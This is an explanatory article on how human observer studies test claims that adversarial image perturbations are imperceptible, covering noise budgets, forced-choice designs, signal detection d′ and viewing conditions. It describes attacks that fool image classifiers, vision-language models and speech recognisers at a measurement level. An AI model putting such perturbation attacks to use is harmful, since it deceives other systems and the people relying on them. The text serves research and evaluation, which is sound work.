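# Forced-choice human studies of adversarial image perturbations, and how Thurstone's Case V reads their results

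## What it means for an adversarial perturbation to be visible

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed so that a computer-vision model that labels the original correctly will mislabel the altered version. Papers that present such perturbations often claim that people cannot see them. Researchers can test this claim with a forced choice, in which people look at images and must answer a question, such as whether two pictures are identical or which one was altered. Some papers then convert the counts of right and wrong answers into Z-scores, a scale that goes back to a model of comparison by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone.

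Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs until AlexNet, an image-recognition network, labelled every one in their display an ostrich. They called the alterations "imperceptible" in one place, "hardly perceptible" in another and "visually hard to distinguish" in a third, which are different claims. Their evidence was the altered pictures, printed next to the originals for readers to inspect, and they ran no study with observers.

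In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy limited how much each value in an image may change, and many later papers have kept that kind of limit. An ordinary digital image stores each pixel as three whole-number values from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. The noise budget, written ε or η, is the most that any of these values may change, and papers usually give it as a fraction of 255. With a budget of 8/255, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The budget doesn't limit how many values change, so an attack may shift all 268,203 values in a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels.

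The original argument for such a limit was that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than one step of 1/255, so a classifier should ignore changes that small. In the best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues use a budget of 0.007, which they match to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. Budgets are now often several steps, commonly 4, 8 or 16, and the precision of the file doesn't determine whether people can see changes of that size.

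### Three claims under one word

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sorted attacks by how well the change must be hidden from people. An *indistinguishable* perturbation is one that nobody can detect, even by comparing the image with the original. A *non-suspicious* input only has to look real to a person who sees it alone. A *content-preserving* perturbation is allowed, however obvious it is, as long as the picture still shows the same thing. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match only needs to preserve the content, since viewers will tolerate odd cropping. Someone on a blacklist who walks past both a face-recognition camera and a guard needs a disguise that the guard does not find suspicious. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would need an indistinguishable change and found no compelling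 case, but papers still claim indistinguishability.

Preserving the content is the easiest of these standards to meet. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), 349 online participants viewed original and altered handwritten digits, and the vast majority of the altered digits remained recognisable. Goodfellow and colleagues rely on the same standard when they raise the budget on handwritten digits to a quarter of the full range, about 64/255, and remark that people read such images without difficulty. The digits are easy to read, but the grey noise is plainly visible. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, likewise found that people rarely misnamed the object in photographs with a budget of 16/255. None of these results shows whether the participants saw that something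 had changed. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, produced the opposite failure by building images with large, obvious changes that a model still labels correctly while people struggle to recognise the object, although his direct evidence on people comes from a pilot with five participants.

Perturbations are harder to detect when an image is shown without the original, but people can still detect them at budgets in common use. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people 50 bird photographs one at a time and asked whether each was perturbed. Participants missed nearly all the images with a budget of 1/255, but caught a majority at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255. A habit of answering "perturbed" cannot explain the 8/255 result, because the same people rarely gave that answer for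 the 1/255 images.

The design helped participants somewhat. The instructions showed a clean image beside one at 8/255, and each set of 50 contained ten photographs in five versions, so an attentive viewer could compare across trials. Someone who saw a single altered photograph without warning would presumably notice less. Changes made by attacks without a pixel limit are also visible. *SCOOTER* (2025), based on more than 30,000 crowd-sourced ratings, found that people easily told authentic images from ones modified by such attacks, although earlier papers had described the results as imperceptible.

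Authors still move between these meanings, or assert the strongest one with very little evidence. In *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026), the two images "look identical to a human" by definition, at a budget of 16/255. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) illustrates imperceptibility at 8/255 with a single image before and after the attack. Others have become more careful. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes noise of that size as small, concedes that it is visible on close inspection in a minority of images, and does not claim that it is invisible.

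### Why a pixel limit does not settle visibility

The budget caps the largest change to any one value, but visibility also depends on other things. One is how many pixels change, which *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) raises but sets aside as of little practical importance. Location and colour matter too. According to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), people notice the same change more readily on a flat surface than on a textured one, and are more sensitive to shifts in red and green than in blue. Gilmer and colleagues point out that moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to spot, yet for most images it is a large change in pixel terms. They add that detection depends on how long people look and whether they have any reason to search.

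The level of noise that people consider imperceivable can vary widely between attacks. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election-security experts examined physical examples and chose these levels by majority vote. They chose 16/255 for an attack that could alter every pixel and 64/255 for one that also had to limit the number of altered pixels.

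The most direct measurement comes from Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*. They reasoned that if a measure of image distance matches human vision, every change that people can only just notice should lie at the same distance from the original, whatever its form. They tested ten "directions" of change on each of three photographs (a panda, a macaw and a cat). Two directions came from standard attacks, and the other eight were artificial patterns, ranging from changing only the red value of a single central pixel to changing every value in the image.

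Each participant started with the original image, pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change one step at a time, and submitted the image when it first looked just noticeably different. Participants could go back to look at the original again. Each person did 34 trials, four of which were attention checks. In these, the image abruptly became noisy at step 20, and the analysis excluded anyone who did not submit it between steps 18 and 22. Of 68 people recruited online, 42 passed all four checks.

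People noticed a standard attack's pattern on the panda image once the largest pixel difference reached 4 on the scale of 0 to 255, half the customary limit of 8. When the change was confined to a central rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels on the cat image, they did not notice it until the difference reached 35. Inception V3, the classifier that Sen and colleagues used, labelled the cat a lynx from 20 upwards. Changes of between 20 and 35 in this rectangle therefore fool the classifier without people noticing, and a defence built around a limit of 8 does not cover them.

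For each photograph and each measure, Sen and colleagues divided the largest just-noticeable distance by the smallest. A measure that fits human vision would give a ratio of 1. The largest pixel change gave about 14 for all three photographs, and structural similarity, a formula designed to track perceived image quality, gave roughly 12,000 to 57,000. Some of this spread must come from patterns that no attacker would use. In about half the trials with a single red value, for example, participants noticed no change even at the maximum of 128. The figures above exclude those trials, which tends if anything to shrink the ratio, as does testing only ten directions.

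The structural-similarity result also counts against a common substitute for human observers, computing a perceptual distance and reporting that it is low. *RAID* (2025), a dataset of altered images, reports such distances but states that a low value is no evidence of human imperceptibility, and it declines to call even its 8/255 perturbations imperceptible. Of the 32 recent papers that Sen and colleagues surveyed, 27 measured visibility by pixel distance. Half of those 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed a good match with human perception without offering evidence.

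### Right answers, wrong answers and chance

Sen and colleagues let each participant decide when a difference was noticeable. People differ in how certain they want to be before they submit an answer, so two people with the same eyesight can produce different thresholds. Forced choice removes much of this freedom. For example, the observer sees an original and its perturbed version side by side and has to pick the perturbed one, even when unsure. *Accuracy* is the share of trials answered correctly, and the *error rate* is the remainder, so 60 correct answers in 100 trials give an accuracy of 60% and an error rate of 40%.

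An observer who sees no difference can only guess, and will be right half the time on average. This 50% is the *chance level* of the task. Individual scores vary around it, and they vary more on shorter tests. In 100 trials, a guesser gets between 40 and 60 right about 96% of the time. In 30 trials, a guesser gets between 10 and 20 right about as often, which is a range of 33% to 67%. On a short test, a person who sees the change slightly can therefore get the same score as a person who does not see it at all.

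Published studies compare scores with this benchmark. In *AUV-Fusion* (2025), participants had to identify the original in each pair, and a score close to 0.5 counts as a sign that they could not. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), 598 online workers saw pairs of images for three seconds and picked the realistic one. They chose the altered image 47.6% of the time for one attack and 43.3% for another, and the paper concludes that workers "have a hard time distinguishing them". The task was hard, but each attack had 600 pairs and at least ten workers judged each pair. In 6,000 fair coin tosses, the share of heads is very rarely more than two percentage points from 50%. Even allowing for the fact that judgements by the same worker are not independent, 43.3% suggests that workers could sometimes tell which image was altered.

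Much smaller departures from 50% can be real. Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of one photograph and asked which looked more like an unrelated object, for instance which of two omelettes was more like a cat. With a budget of only 2/255, people gave the answer the attack favoured on 52% of trials, which, with 389 participants, was reliably above 50%. This shows that the noise influenced their choices, but not that anyone could have pointed to it.

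Accuracy far below chance also indicates that a perturbation is visible, so a high error rate by itself is a poor measure of invisibility. Someone who picks the wrong image on 90 trials out of 100 must be seeing a difference to be wrong so consistently. Perhaps the noise makes the altered picture look sharper, and the observer takes the sharper one for the original.

In the user study of *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), participants judged 30 pairs of face photographs at each of three noise budgets. At 4/255, the error rate was 0.650, an accuracy of 35%. The authors equate this with random guessing among three answers and conclude that the perturbations are visually indistinguishable in practice. But one in three is the right benchmark only if people who see no difference guess evenly, which is doubtful when one of the answers is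 "both images are the same." The authors also report Z-scores, where higher values mean easier detection.

The calculation behind a Z-score is short. The standard normal curve is the bell-shaped curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Φ(z) stands for the share of the area under the curve that lies to the left of the point z. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, runs the other way: it takes a proportion p and returns the point with that share of the area below it. That point is the Z-score of p. Three values are worth keeping in mind:

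Φ⁻¹(0.50) = 0  Φ⁻¹(0.75) ≈ 0.67  Φ⁻¹(0.35) ≈ −0.39

Half the area lies below the middle of the curve, so 50% gives zero, and anything under 50% gives a negative number. Entering the error rate in place of the accuracy flips the sign, so an error rate of 65% gives +0.39 instead of −0.39. The scale also stretches towards its ends, so a ten-point increase adds 0.25 from 50% to 60% but 1.10 from 89% to 99%.

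This arithmetic doesn't depend on there being an observer. It would give the same −0.39 if 35% of coin tosses came up heads or 35% of days were rainy, and it assigns zero to 50% however many answers the task allows. Treating the number as a distance between two sensations requires further assumptions, which Thurstone's model supplies. People who score 35% may have seen nothing, seen a difference but picked the wrong image, or stopped paying attention halfway through, so the score alone doesn't show what they perceived.

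## The questions put to observers

To interpret a percentage of correct answers, a reader needs to know what task the observers did and what score they would have got by guessing. Studies of adversarial images mostly use three tasks. Observers may see two images and say whether they are identical, see an original and its perturbed version and pick the perturbed one, or see a single image and label it clean or perturbed. The same person can score 51% in one of these tasks and 75% in another, with the same images and the same eyesight.

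### Same or different

In a same-different task, each trial shows two images, side by side or one after the other, and the observer says whether they are identical. "Different" is correct when one image is an original and the other is its perturbed version. The study also needs control trials that show the same image twice, because without them an observer who always answered "different" would appear to detect every perturbation.

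A *hit* is a "different" answer to a pair that differs, and a *false alarm* is a "different" answer to an identical pair. The hit rate is the share of differing pairs that the observer calls different, and the false-alarm rate is the share of identical pairs that the observer calls different. *Response bias* is a preference for one answer over the other, whatever the images show. An observer who wants to be certain before reporting a difference will answer "same" to many pairs that look slightly different, which lowers both rates.

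Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020) ran an early study that included identical pairs, reported in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*. They had noticed that strong attacks leave visible patterns in the smooth parts of a photograph, so they compared a standard attack with a variant that confines its changes to visually busy regions. They paired each of 80 photographs with itself and with the versions produced by the two attacks. Each pair stayed on screen for five seconds, and all 35 participants judged all 240 pairs by clicking "Identical" or "Different". Two thirds of the pairs differed, so a person who always clicked "Different" would have been right 67% of the time.

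On average, participants clicked "Identical" for nearly all identical pairs, less than half of the pairs from the standard attack, and more than half of those from the variant. The variant clearly hides its noise better. Göpfert and colleagues also conclude that people do not perceive its images as differing from the originals, but one of their own tests contradicts this, because participants clicked "Identical" reliably less often for these images than for identical pairs. The error comes partly from comparing the scores with 50%, which assumes that a person who saw no difference would click "Identical" half the time. Such a person would answer as they do for identical pairs, so the right benchmark is the rate of "Identical" answers to those pairs, which was close to 100% in this study.

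Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used the same task to compare seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths. Online workers saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then the other image for a second. They gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Laidlaw and colleagues measured an attack's visibility by its hit rate, the share of its pairs that workers called different. The false-alarm rate was 4.1%.

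The researchers also tested whether a computed distance, LPIPS, could stand in for human observers. LPIPS compares a neural network's internal responses to the two images. For each attack at each strength, they compared the average LPIPS distance with the visibility that workers reported. With AlexNet as the network, the correlation was 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. That is a much better fit than the popular measures achieved in Sen and colleagues' experiment, although the two studies tested different things. The correlation is between averages over many photographs, so it shows little about any single one. It also reflects the ranking of the attacks and the gaps between them, not overall visibility. If all the workers had been more reluctant to answer "different", every hit rate would have fallen, but the correlation could have stayed just as high. The correlation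 therefore doesn't provide an LPIPS value below which a perturbation is invisible.

Some later studies emphasize the hit rate over false alarms. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *SSTA*, tested an attack that shifts pixels slightly within the main object of a photograph instead of adding noise. More than 20 participants compared images with a marked original for up to 100 seconds, zooming in as far as they liked, and said whether each image was the same as the original. They judged 88.98% of the attack's images to be unmodified, and Liu and colleagues conclude that most participants could not distinguish them. That conclusion depends on how participants judged the clean copies mixed in among the images. If they also called 89% of the clean copies unmodified, they could not tell the two kinds apart, but if they called 99% of them unmodified, they flagged altered images eleven times as often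 as clean ones.

*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022), a neuroscience paper, has the tightest same-different design in this group. It tested whether people could see perturbations made to change how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond. Fifty online workers saw two images in quick succession, for a tenth of a second each, and said whether they were completely identical. Each perturbed image appeared in four trials: clean then perturbed, perturbed then clean, clean twice, and perturbed twice. The two images therefore differed in half of the trials, and a person who always gave the same answer would score exactly 50%.

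In the study by Göpfert and colleagues, identical pairs only ever contain originals, so an observer can answer "different" whenever something looks noisy, without comparing the two images. Guo and colleagues included trials that show the perturbed image twice, so this shortcut gives the wrong answer on a quarter of their trials. They also inserted a catch trial, with two entirely different photographs, after every ten trials. Workers got 97.4% of these right, so they were paying attention.

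For the weakest perturbations, ε = 1, accuracy was 51%, which Guo and colleagues describe as close to chance. Their ε measures the total size of the change, as the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, rather than the per-pixel noise budget. They convert a budget of 32/255 on every value to a total of 48.7, so a total of 1, spread evenly over the image, would shift each value by only about two thirds of 1/255. Even at face value, the 51% therefore applies to changes far weaker than the usual budgets of 4, 8 or 16/255.

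### Which one was altered

Observers who must choose which of two images is perturbed are doing a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) task, where the chance level is 50%. The task excludes identical pairs because neither answer would be correct.

Forced-choice observers cannot answer "same" when unsure, which avoids the bias that distorts same-different scores. Christensen, in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, accordingly classes 2AFC as free of response bias, unlike the same-different task. Landy is more cautious in *Signal Detection Theory*, noting that people often favour one position, such as the second of two images shown in succession. If the study randomises the order, this preference pulls scores towards 50%, and someone who sees no difference cannot score above 50% because of it.

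2AFC has a different weakness in that observers must know what they are looking for. Christensen calls it a directional method because the instructions have to name the quality being judged, such as sweetness when comparing two drinks. An observer who plainly sees that two photographs differ, but has no idea which one an attacker altered, would do well in a same-different task and score 50% in 2AFC. A few labelled examples beforehand, or feedback after each trial, would probably solve the problem.

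The wording of the question matters for the same reason. One study from the previous section asked online workers which of two images was more realistic, not which was altered. A worker could notice the change, find the new colours more natural, and so give a wrong answer.

In a *duo-trio* test, the observer sees a marked original and two other images, and picks the one that matches the original. The observer does not need to know what noise looks like, but has to judge which of two differences is smaller. This is harder, so scores are lower for the same perturbation.

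### Clean or perturbed

In a labelling task the observer sees one image and says whether it is clean or perturbed. A hit is now a "perturbed" answer to a perturbed image, and a false alarm is a "perturbed" answer to a clean one. Of the three tasks, this is the closest to ordinary viewing, where people have no original to compare with, except that participants know there is something to look for. It is also highly susceptible to response bias, because each participant must decide how much apparent noise is enough to call an image perturbed.

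Participants' expectations affect that decision. Landy explains that a person who believes most trials contain a signal should need only weak evidence to answer "yes", and that people do shift in this direction, though usually less than they should. In the bird-photograph survey by Redgrave and Czajka, 40 of every 50 images were perturbed, so a participant who labelled every image "perturbed" would have been right 80% of the time. They also found that people flagged more than 80% of the images at 8/255, but this is a hit rate for that budget alone and is unrelated to the first figure.

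The survey mixed clean images with images perturbed at all four budgets (1, 2, 4 and 8/255), so the budgets share one false-alarm rate and any difference in visibility appears only in their hit rates. Redgrave and Czajka suggest that perturbations at 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as truly successful attacks. They add that weak perturbations are the greater risk wherever a human operator might spot the strong ones.

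Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, ran a more balanced version to test M-Attack-V2, their attack on AI models that read both images and text. Participants labelled 50 images, half perturbed and half clean. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, they flagged 42% of the perturbed images and correctly passed 98% of the clean ones. With 8/255, they flagged 27.4% and passed 93.1%. Zhao and colleagues stress that people missed 58% of the stronger perturbations even though they were looking for them.

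Signal detection theory, which Landy reviews, provides a measure that separates caution from eyesight, so it can show how much of that 58% is due to the participants' caution. It assumes that every image produces a sensation, here an impression of noisiness, whose strength varies between viewings of the same image. For clean images the strengths follow a bell curve, and for perturbed images they follow one of the same width, shifted towards stronger sensations. The observer sets a *criterion* and answers "perturbed" whenever the sensation exceeds it.

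The distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their common standard deviation, is the discriminability, *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"). A stricter criterion lowers the hit rate and the false-alarm rate but leaves the curves where they are. Together the two rates determine d′:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

Φ⁻¹ is the function from the previous section that turns a proportion into a Z-score. An observer whose two rates are equal has a d′ of zero, whether both are 5% or both are 60%.

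For M-Attack-V2 at 16/255, the hit rate is 0.42 and the false-alarm rate is 0.02, so d′ = −0.20 − (−2.05) = 1.85, which is a good deal of sensitivity. At 8/255 the rates are 0.274 and 0.069, and d′ is 0.88. If the participants had set their criterion midway between the two curves at 16/255, the theory predicts that they would have flagged 82% of the perturbed images and 18% of the clean ones. They missed 58% of the perturbed images largely because they were very reluctant to flag a clean one.

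The d′ of 1.85 is imprecise. A false-alarm rate of 2% is half an image out of 25, and if the true rate were 4%, d′ would be 1.55. Many individual participants presumably had no false alarms, and their d′ can't be calculated because Φ⁻¹(0) is infinite. One remedy Landy describes is to add half a trial to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes). It would also help to ask participants how confident they are, say on a five-point scale. The analyst could then set the cutoff between "clean" and "perturbed" at four different places and check whether d′ stays the same.

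False alarms also matter when comparing studies. At a nominal 8/255, participants flagged 27% of the images in one survey and more than 80% in the other. The attacks and the photographs differed, which may explain much of the gap. But Redgrave and Czajka also trained people on examples and showed them mostly perturbed images, both of which could make people more willing to answer "perturbed". The hit rates alone aren't enough to tell how much of the gap comes from the noise itself.

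Zhao and colleagues ran a second study that looks similar but measures something else. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks at 16/255, and had to select the 20 that seemed most perturbed. They were told that exactly half of the images were perturbed, although all of them were. They selected 84% of the images from one older attack, 54% from another, 30% from M-Attack and 32% from M-Attack-V2. These percentages would average 50% whatever people saw, because each participant selected 20 of the 40 images.

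The study therefore ranks the attacks without measuring how visible any of them is. M-Attack-V2 might have been obvious in every image and still received 32%, as long as two of the other attacks looked worse. If those two attacks had been subtler, participants would have filled their quota with more images from M-Attack and M-Attack-V2. The study also included no clean images, so it has no false-alarm rate and can't provide a d′ for distinguishing clean images from perturbed ones.

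### From one task to another

Because d′ describes the observer and the images, it can predict the score in one task from the answers in another. In 2AFC the observer has two sensations, one from each image, and picks the image that gives the stronger impression of noise. The difference between the two sensations has a mean of d′. Its standard deviation is √2, because both sensations vary, independently of each other, and their variances of 1 add up to 2. The observer is right whenever the difference comes out above zero, which gives

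accuracy in 2AFC = Φ(d′/√2)

Observers would be expected to pick correctly 50% of the time with a d′ of zero and 76% of the time with a d′ of 1. Based on the labelling results for M-Attack-V2, people shown each perturbed image next to its original would be expected to pick correctly about 90% of the time at 16/255 and 73% at 8/255. They might do better, since they could compare details with the original.

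In a same-different task the calculation depends on how people decide. A common assumption is the *differencing rule*, under which the observer compares the two sensations and answers "different" if they are more than some amount k apart, in either direction. For an identical pair the difference between the sensations is centred on zero, and for a differing pair it is centred on d′, so

false-alarm rate = 2Φ(−k/√2)

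hit rate = Φ((d′ − k)/√2) + Φ((−d′ − k)/√2)

The second term of the hit rate covers trials in which the original, by chance, looks much noisier to the observer than the perturbed image. The observer still answers "different", and the answer counts as correct.

In an invented example, an observer answers "different" to 30% of differing pairs and 20% of identical pairs. With equal numbers of each, the accuracy is the average of 30% and 80%, which is only 55%. The false-alarm rate determines k. Setting 2Φ(−k/√2) to 0.20 gives a k/√2 of 1.28 and a k of 1.81. The d′ that produces a hit rate of 0.30 with this k is easiest to find by trial and error. A value of 0.97 works, since the two terms of the hit rate are then about 0.275 and 0.025. In 2AFC the same observer should be right Φ(0.97/√2) of the time, or about 75%.

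The two scores are so far apart because observers can use the direction of a difference in 2AFC but not in the same-different task. In 2AFC, an observer who feels that the left image is slightly noisier can choose it and will be right more often than not. In the same-different task, a slight difference is nearly useless as evidence, because two viewings of the same image often feel slightly different too. Only large differences are useful, and they are rare at a d′ of 0.97.

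The observer's caution then lowers the score further. The table shows this effect as the observer becomes stricter about answering "different" while d′ stays at 0.97.

| "Different" to identical pairs | "Different" to differing pairs | Same-different accuracy | Predicted 2AFC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 55% | 75% |
| 20% | 30% | 55% | 75% |
| 5% | 11% | 53% | 75% |
| 1% | 3% | 51% | 75% |

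This observer can score at most about 55% in the same-different task, whatever the criterion. With a strict criterion, the observer scores 51%, the figure Guo and colleagues reported. An online worker who sees two different photographs about every ten trials could easily come to answer "different" only when the difference is that obvious.

The workers in that study may or may not have seen the perturbations at ε = 1, where their measured accuracy was 51%. If they saw nothing, their true accuracy was 50%, and the difference could be chance. The experiment's roughly 138,000 trials were spread over several strengths, and even 10,000 trials at ε = 1 would leave a margin of about one percentage point either way. But if the true accuracy was 51% and the workers followed the differencing rule, they would have scored at least 61% in 2AFC whatever their criterion, and possibly much more. With equal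 numbers of differing and identical pairs, bias alone gives a score of 50%, but people who score near 50% may still have seen something. The separate rates of hits and false alarms would narrow the range of possible 2AFC scores a good deal.

The workers in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues called identical pairs different only 4.1% of the time. At that false-alarm rate, even an attack whose pairs they called different only 10% of the time would have a d′ of about 1.06 under the differencing rule, and a predicted 2AFC score of 77%.

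All these predictions depend on a model, and a different model gives much lower ones. Landy describes *threshold models*, in which the observer either detects the signal or does not, and may guess when it goes undetected. In the invented example, the observer answers "different" to 20% of identical pairs, and under a threshold model those answers must be guesses. To reach 30% on differing pairs, the observer has to detect the change in one pair out of eight and guess at the same rate on the rest. In 2AFC, this observer would be right on that eighth of the trials and on half of the others, for a total of 56% instead of 75%.

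Under both models, a hit rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 20% indicate that the observer is seeing something, provided there were enough trials to trust the rates, but the models give different estimates of how much. People may also switch rules during a test, or look for noise in either image as a shortcut, and then neither calculation is quite right. Running the 2AFC task is a better way to find the 2AFC score than relying on the conversion.

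Using the formula for the wrong task can also make an observer look much less sensitive. Putting 30% and 20% into the labelling formula, as though the observer had judged single images, gives a d′ of 0.32 and a predicted 2AFC score of only 59%. By Christensen's formula, an observer with a d′ of 0.97 would score 58% in a duo-trio test. Readers can therefore learn very little from "58% correct" if the paper doesn't describe the task.

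### Why a forced choice can reveal what a report misses

When people label an image or say whether two images are the same, a sensation affects their answer only if it passes a criterion, so the data don't record weaker ones. For example, an observer, again with a d′ of 0.97, who labels single images and is strict enough to flag only 2% of the clean ones will flag about 14% of the perturbed images and pass the other 86% as clean. But the sensations from those missed images still tend to be a little stronger than the sensations from clean ones. In a forced choice, these weak sensations also count, because the observer compares two sensations directly.

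People can have information that their first answers don't reveal, and psychologists have seen this in cases much more striking than image noise. *Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) collects several. Some patients who are blind because of damage to the visual cortex can't say how a line in front of them is oriented, but may answer correctly when they have to choose between "horizontal" and "vertical". People who misreport where a remembered object was can do better than chance with a second or third guess.

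Lepori and Firestone tested an adversarial claim about sound rather than images. Earlier researchers had distorted spoken commands so that a speech-recognition system still understood them while people, apparently, heard only noise. They described the commands as unintelligible to humans because none of their listeners could write down the hidden message. Lepori and Firestone made new clips by the same method and asked easier questions. In one experiment, listeners heard a clip forwards and backwards and chose the version that contained English. In others, they supplied the last word of a familiar phrase or answered a simple sum posed in the distorted speech. Listeners who could not easily transcribe such clips succeeded at all of these tasks.

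Writing down a whole sentence is an unusually demanding test, so the gap between report and ability was probably wider than it would be for a yes-or-no question about an image. The experiments also used no perturbed photographs, but they show that an adversarial stimulus can seem imperceptible, or nearly so, because of the question researchers asked about it.

A 2AFC score reliably above 50% refutes the claim that nobody can tell a perturbed image from its original, even if every participant reports having guessed. The labelling task is better suited to the weaker claim that a person who comes across the image will not become suspicious, because 2AFC is more sensitive and would fail many perturbations that no ordinary viewer would notice.

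## Viewing conditions, observers and images

Observers can miss a perturbation when the original photograph and its perturbed copy are side by side, then spot it at once when the two alternate in the same place. Screen brightness, viewing distance, time allowed, practice and the choice of photographs also affect the score. A result such as "52% correct" therefore applies to one set-up, and it is weak evidence that the perturbation is invisible if that set-up made it hard to see.

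### Side by side, in succession or flickering

In a side-by-side display, observers have to look at a patch of one image, remember it and find the same patch in the other. Faint noise is hard to remember precisely enough to compare. In a successive display, the images appear in the same place one after the other. If there is no gap between them, all the altered pixels change at once, which is easy to notice. Mikhailiuk, Ye and Mantiuk (2021), in *The effect of display brightness and viewing distance*, removed this cue by inserting half a second of plain grey whenever observers switched to a different level of compression. The quarter-second blank in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues would have had a similar effect.

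A flickering display alternates the original and the altered version in the same place several times a second, so the altered areas shimmer while everything else stays still. The best measurements of how much this helps observers come from research on image compression, which also leaves faint flaws, called artefacts.

In *Subjective Assessment of Global Picture-Wise Just Noticeable Difference*, Lin, Jenadeleh and colleagues had laboratory observers find the weakest compression that produced a noticeable flicker, typically between levels 60 and 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. Online workers picked the better of the versions shown side by side. Their answers imply they would choose the original over level 70 only about 64% of the time. Lin and colleagues conclude that the flicker test is about twice as sensitive, but the two groups also differed in equipment and supervision, which may explain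 part of the gap.

Sneyers, Jenadeleh and Saupe (2025), in *AIC-3 and HDR image quality assessment*, report a cleaner comparison of plain and boosted displays, using the same laboratories and images for both. Observers saw two compressed versions of a photograph and said which was more distorted, or that they were not sure. In the plain display, a button swapped both versions for the original. In the boosted display, both versions were twice as large and alternated with the original at 10 Hz. When the versions were two steps apart in compression, observers answered correctly 72% of the time in the plain display and 87% in the boosted one, where they took half as long. Zoom and flicker changed together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

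A flicker test can also be too sensitive. Au, Allison and Wilcox (2025), in *Forced Choice Methods for Assessing Visual Fidelity*, conclude that such a test is very unlikely to miss an artefact that people would see in normal viewing, but may flag artefacts that cause no trouble in practice. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that people would not see a perturbation in normal viewing, but a perturbation that fails might still go unnoticed on a web page.

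Viewing time matters too, but a time limit sets only the maximum. In the plain display, people spent 10.8 seconds on average on the closest pairs, so a five-second limit would have cut many of them short. Jenadeleh, Heß and colleagues, in *Impact of feedback on crowdsourced visual quality assessment with paired comparisons*, gave online workers eight seconds to look at each pair, and the workers answered in under three on average. The tasks differed, but workers paid a fixed sum per task also have a reason to hurry. An online study with a generous time limit should report how long people took.

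### Screen, distance and file

How coarse image noise looks depends on both viewing distance and pixel size, so researchers combine the two as *pixels per degree*, the number of pixels in one degree of the observer's field of view. One degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. At 60 pixels per degree, noise that alternates from one pixel to the next is about as fine as a person with normal eyesight can resolve. Halving the distance gives 30 pixels per degree and makes the same noise look twice as coarse.

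Mikhailiuk and colleagues tested 19 people at both distances, on a screen as bright as an ordinary monitor and on one as dark as a dimmed phone. Compression artefacts were easiest to see on the bright screen from close up and hardest on the dark screen from further away. Brightness generally had more effect than distance. That may not hold for adversarial noise, which is often finer than compression artefacts, so distance should reduce its visibility more.

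In an online study, the image on the screen may not match the file. A browser that shrinks a photograph to fit the window blends neighbouring pixels, which weakens noise. If an attack randomly moves every pixel value up or down by 8, shrinking the image to half its width and height averages the changes in blocks of four pixels and reduces their typical size from 8 to 4. If the changes alternate like the squares of a chessboard, they cancel out completely.

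Jenadeleh and colleagues required large screens and displayed their images at one *logical* pixel per image pixel, a logical pixel being the unit a browser uses to lay out a page. This prevents shrinking, but on many laptops a logical pixel covers more than one physical pixel, so the browser may still enlarge and smooth the image.

Browsers don't normally recompress images, but a website or survey platform may convert uploads to JPEG, which removes some fine noise and adds artefacts to both images in a pair. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* that JPEG compression at 50% quality and moderate resizing had little effect on how well their perturbations worked. A study could therefore show people a weakened perturbation while the attack's success rate looks normal. Researchers can avoid this by using a lossless format, fixing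 the display size and checking the delivered file against the original.

### A laboratory, a single room and people's own screens

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, ran their study in a room with grey walls and controlled lighting, calibrated to international recommendations for judging television pictures. They applied six attacks at five strengths to 12 photographs, producing 360 altered images. Eighteen non-expert observers passed tests of colour vision and visual acuity, practised on other images, and then rated all 360 over three sessions of at most 20 minutes each.

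Participants rated the images rather than making a forced choice. They knew the original was always on the left, and they graded the altered image from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible"), with 4 for "perceptible, but not annoying". The average on this scale can be close to "imperceptible" even when half the participants saw the noise. If nine of the 18 saw it and gave a 4, and the other nine gave a 5, the image would score 4.5. The rated images included no unaltered copy, so the study has no equivalent of a false-alarm rate.

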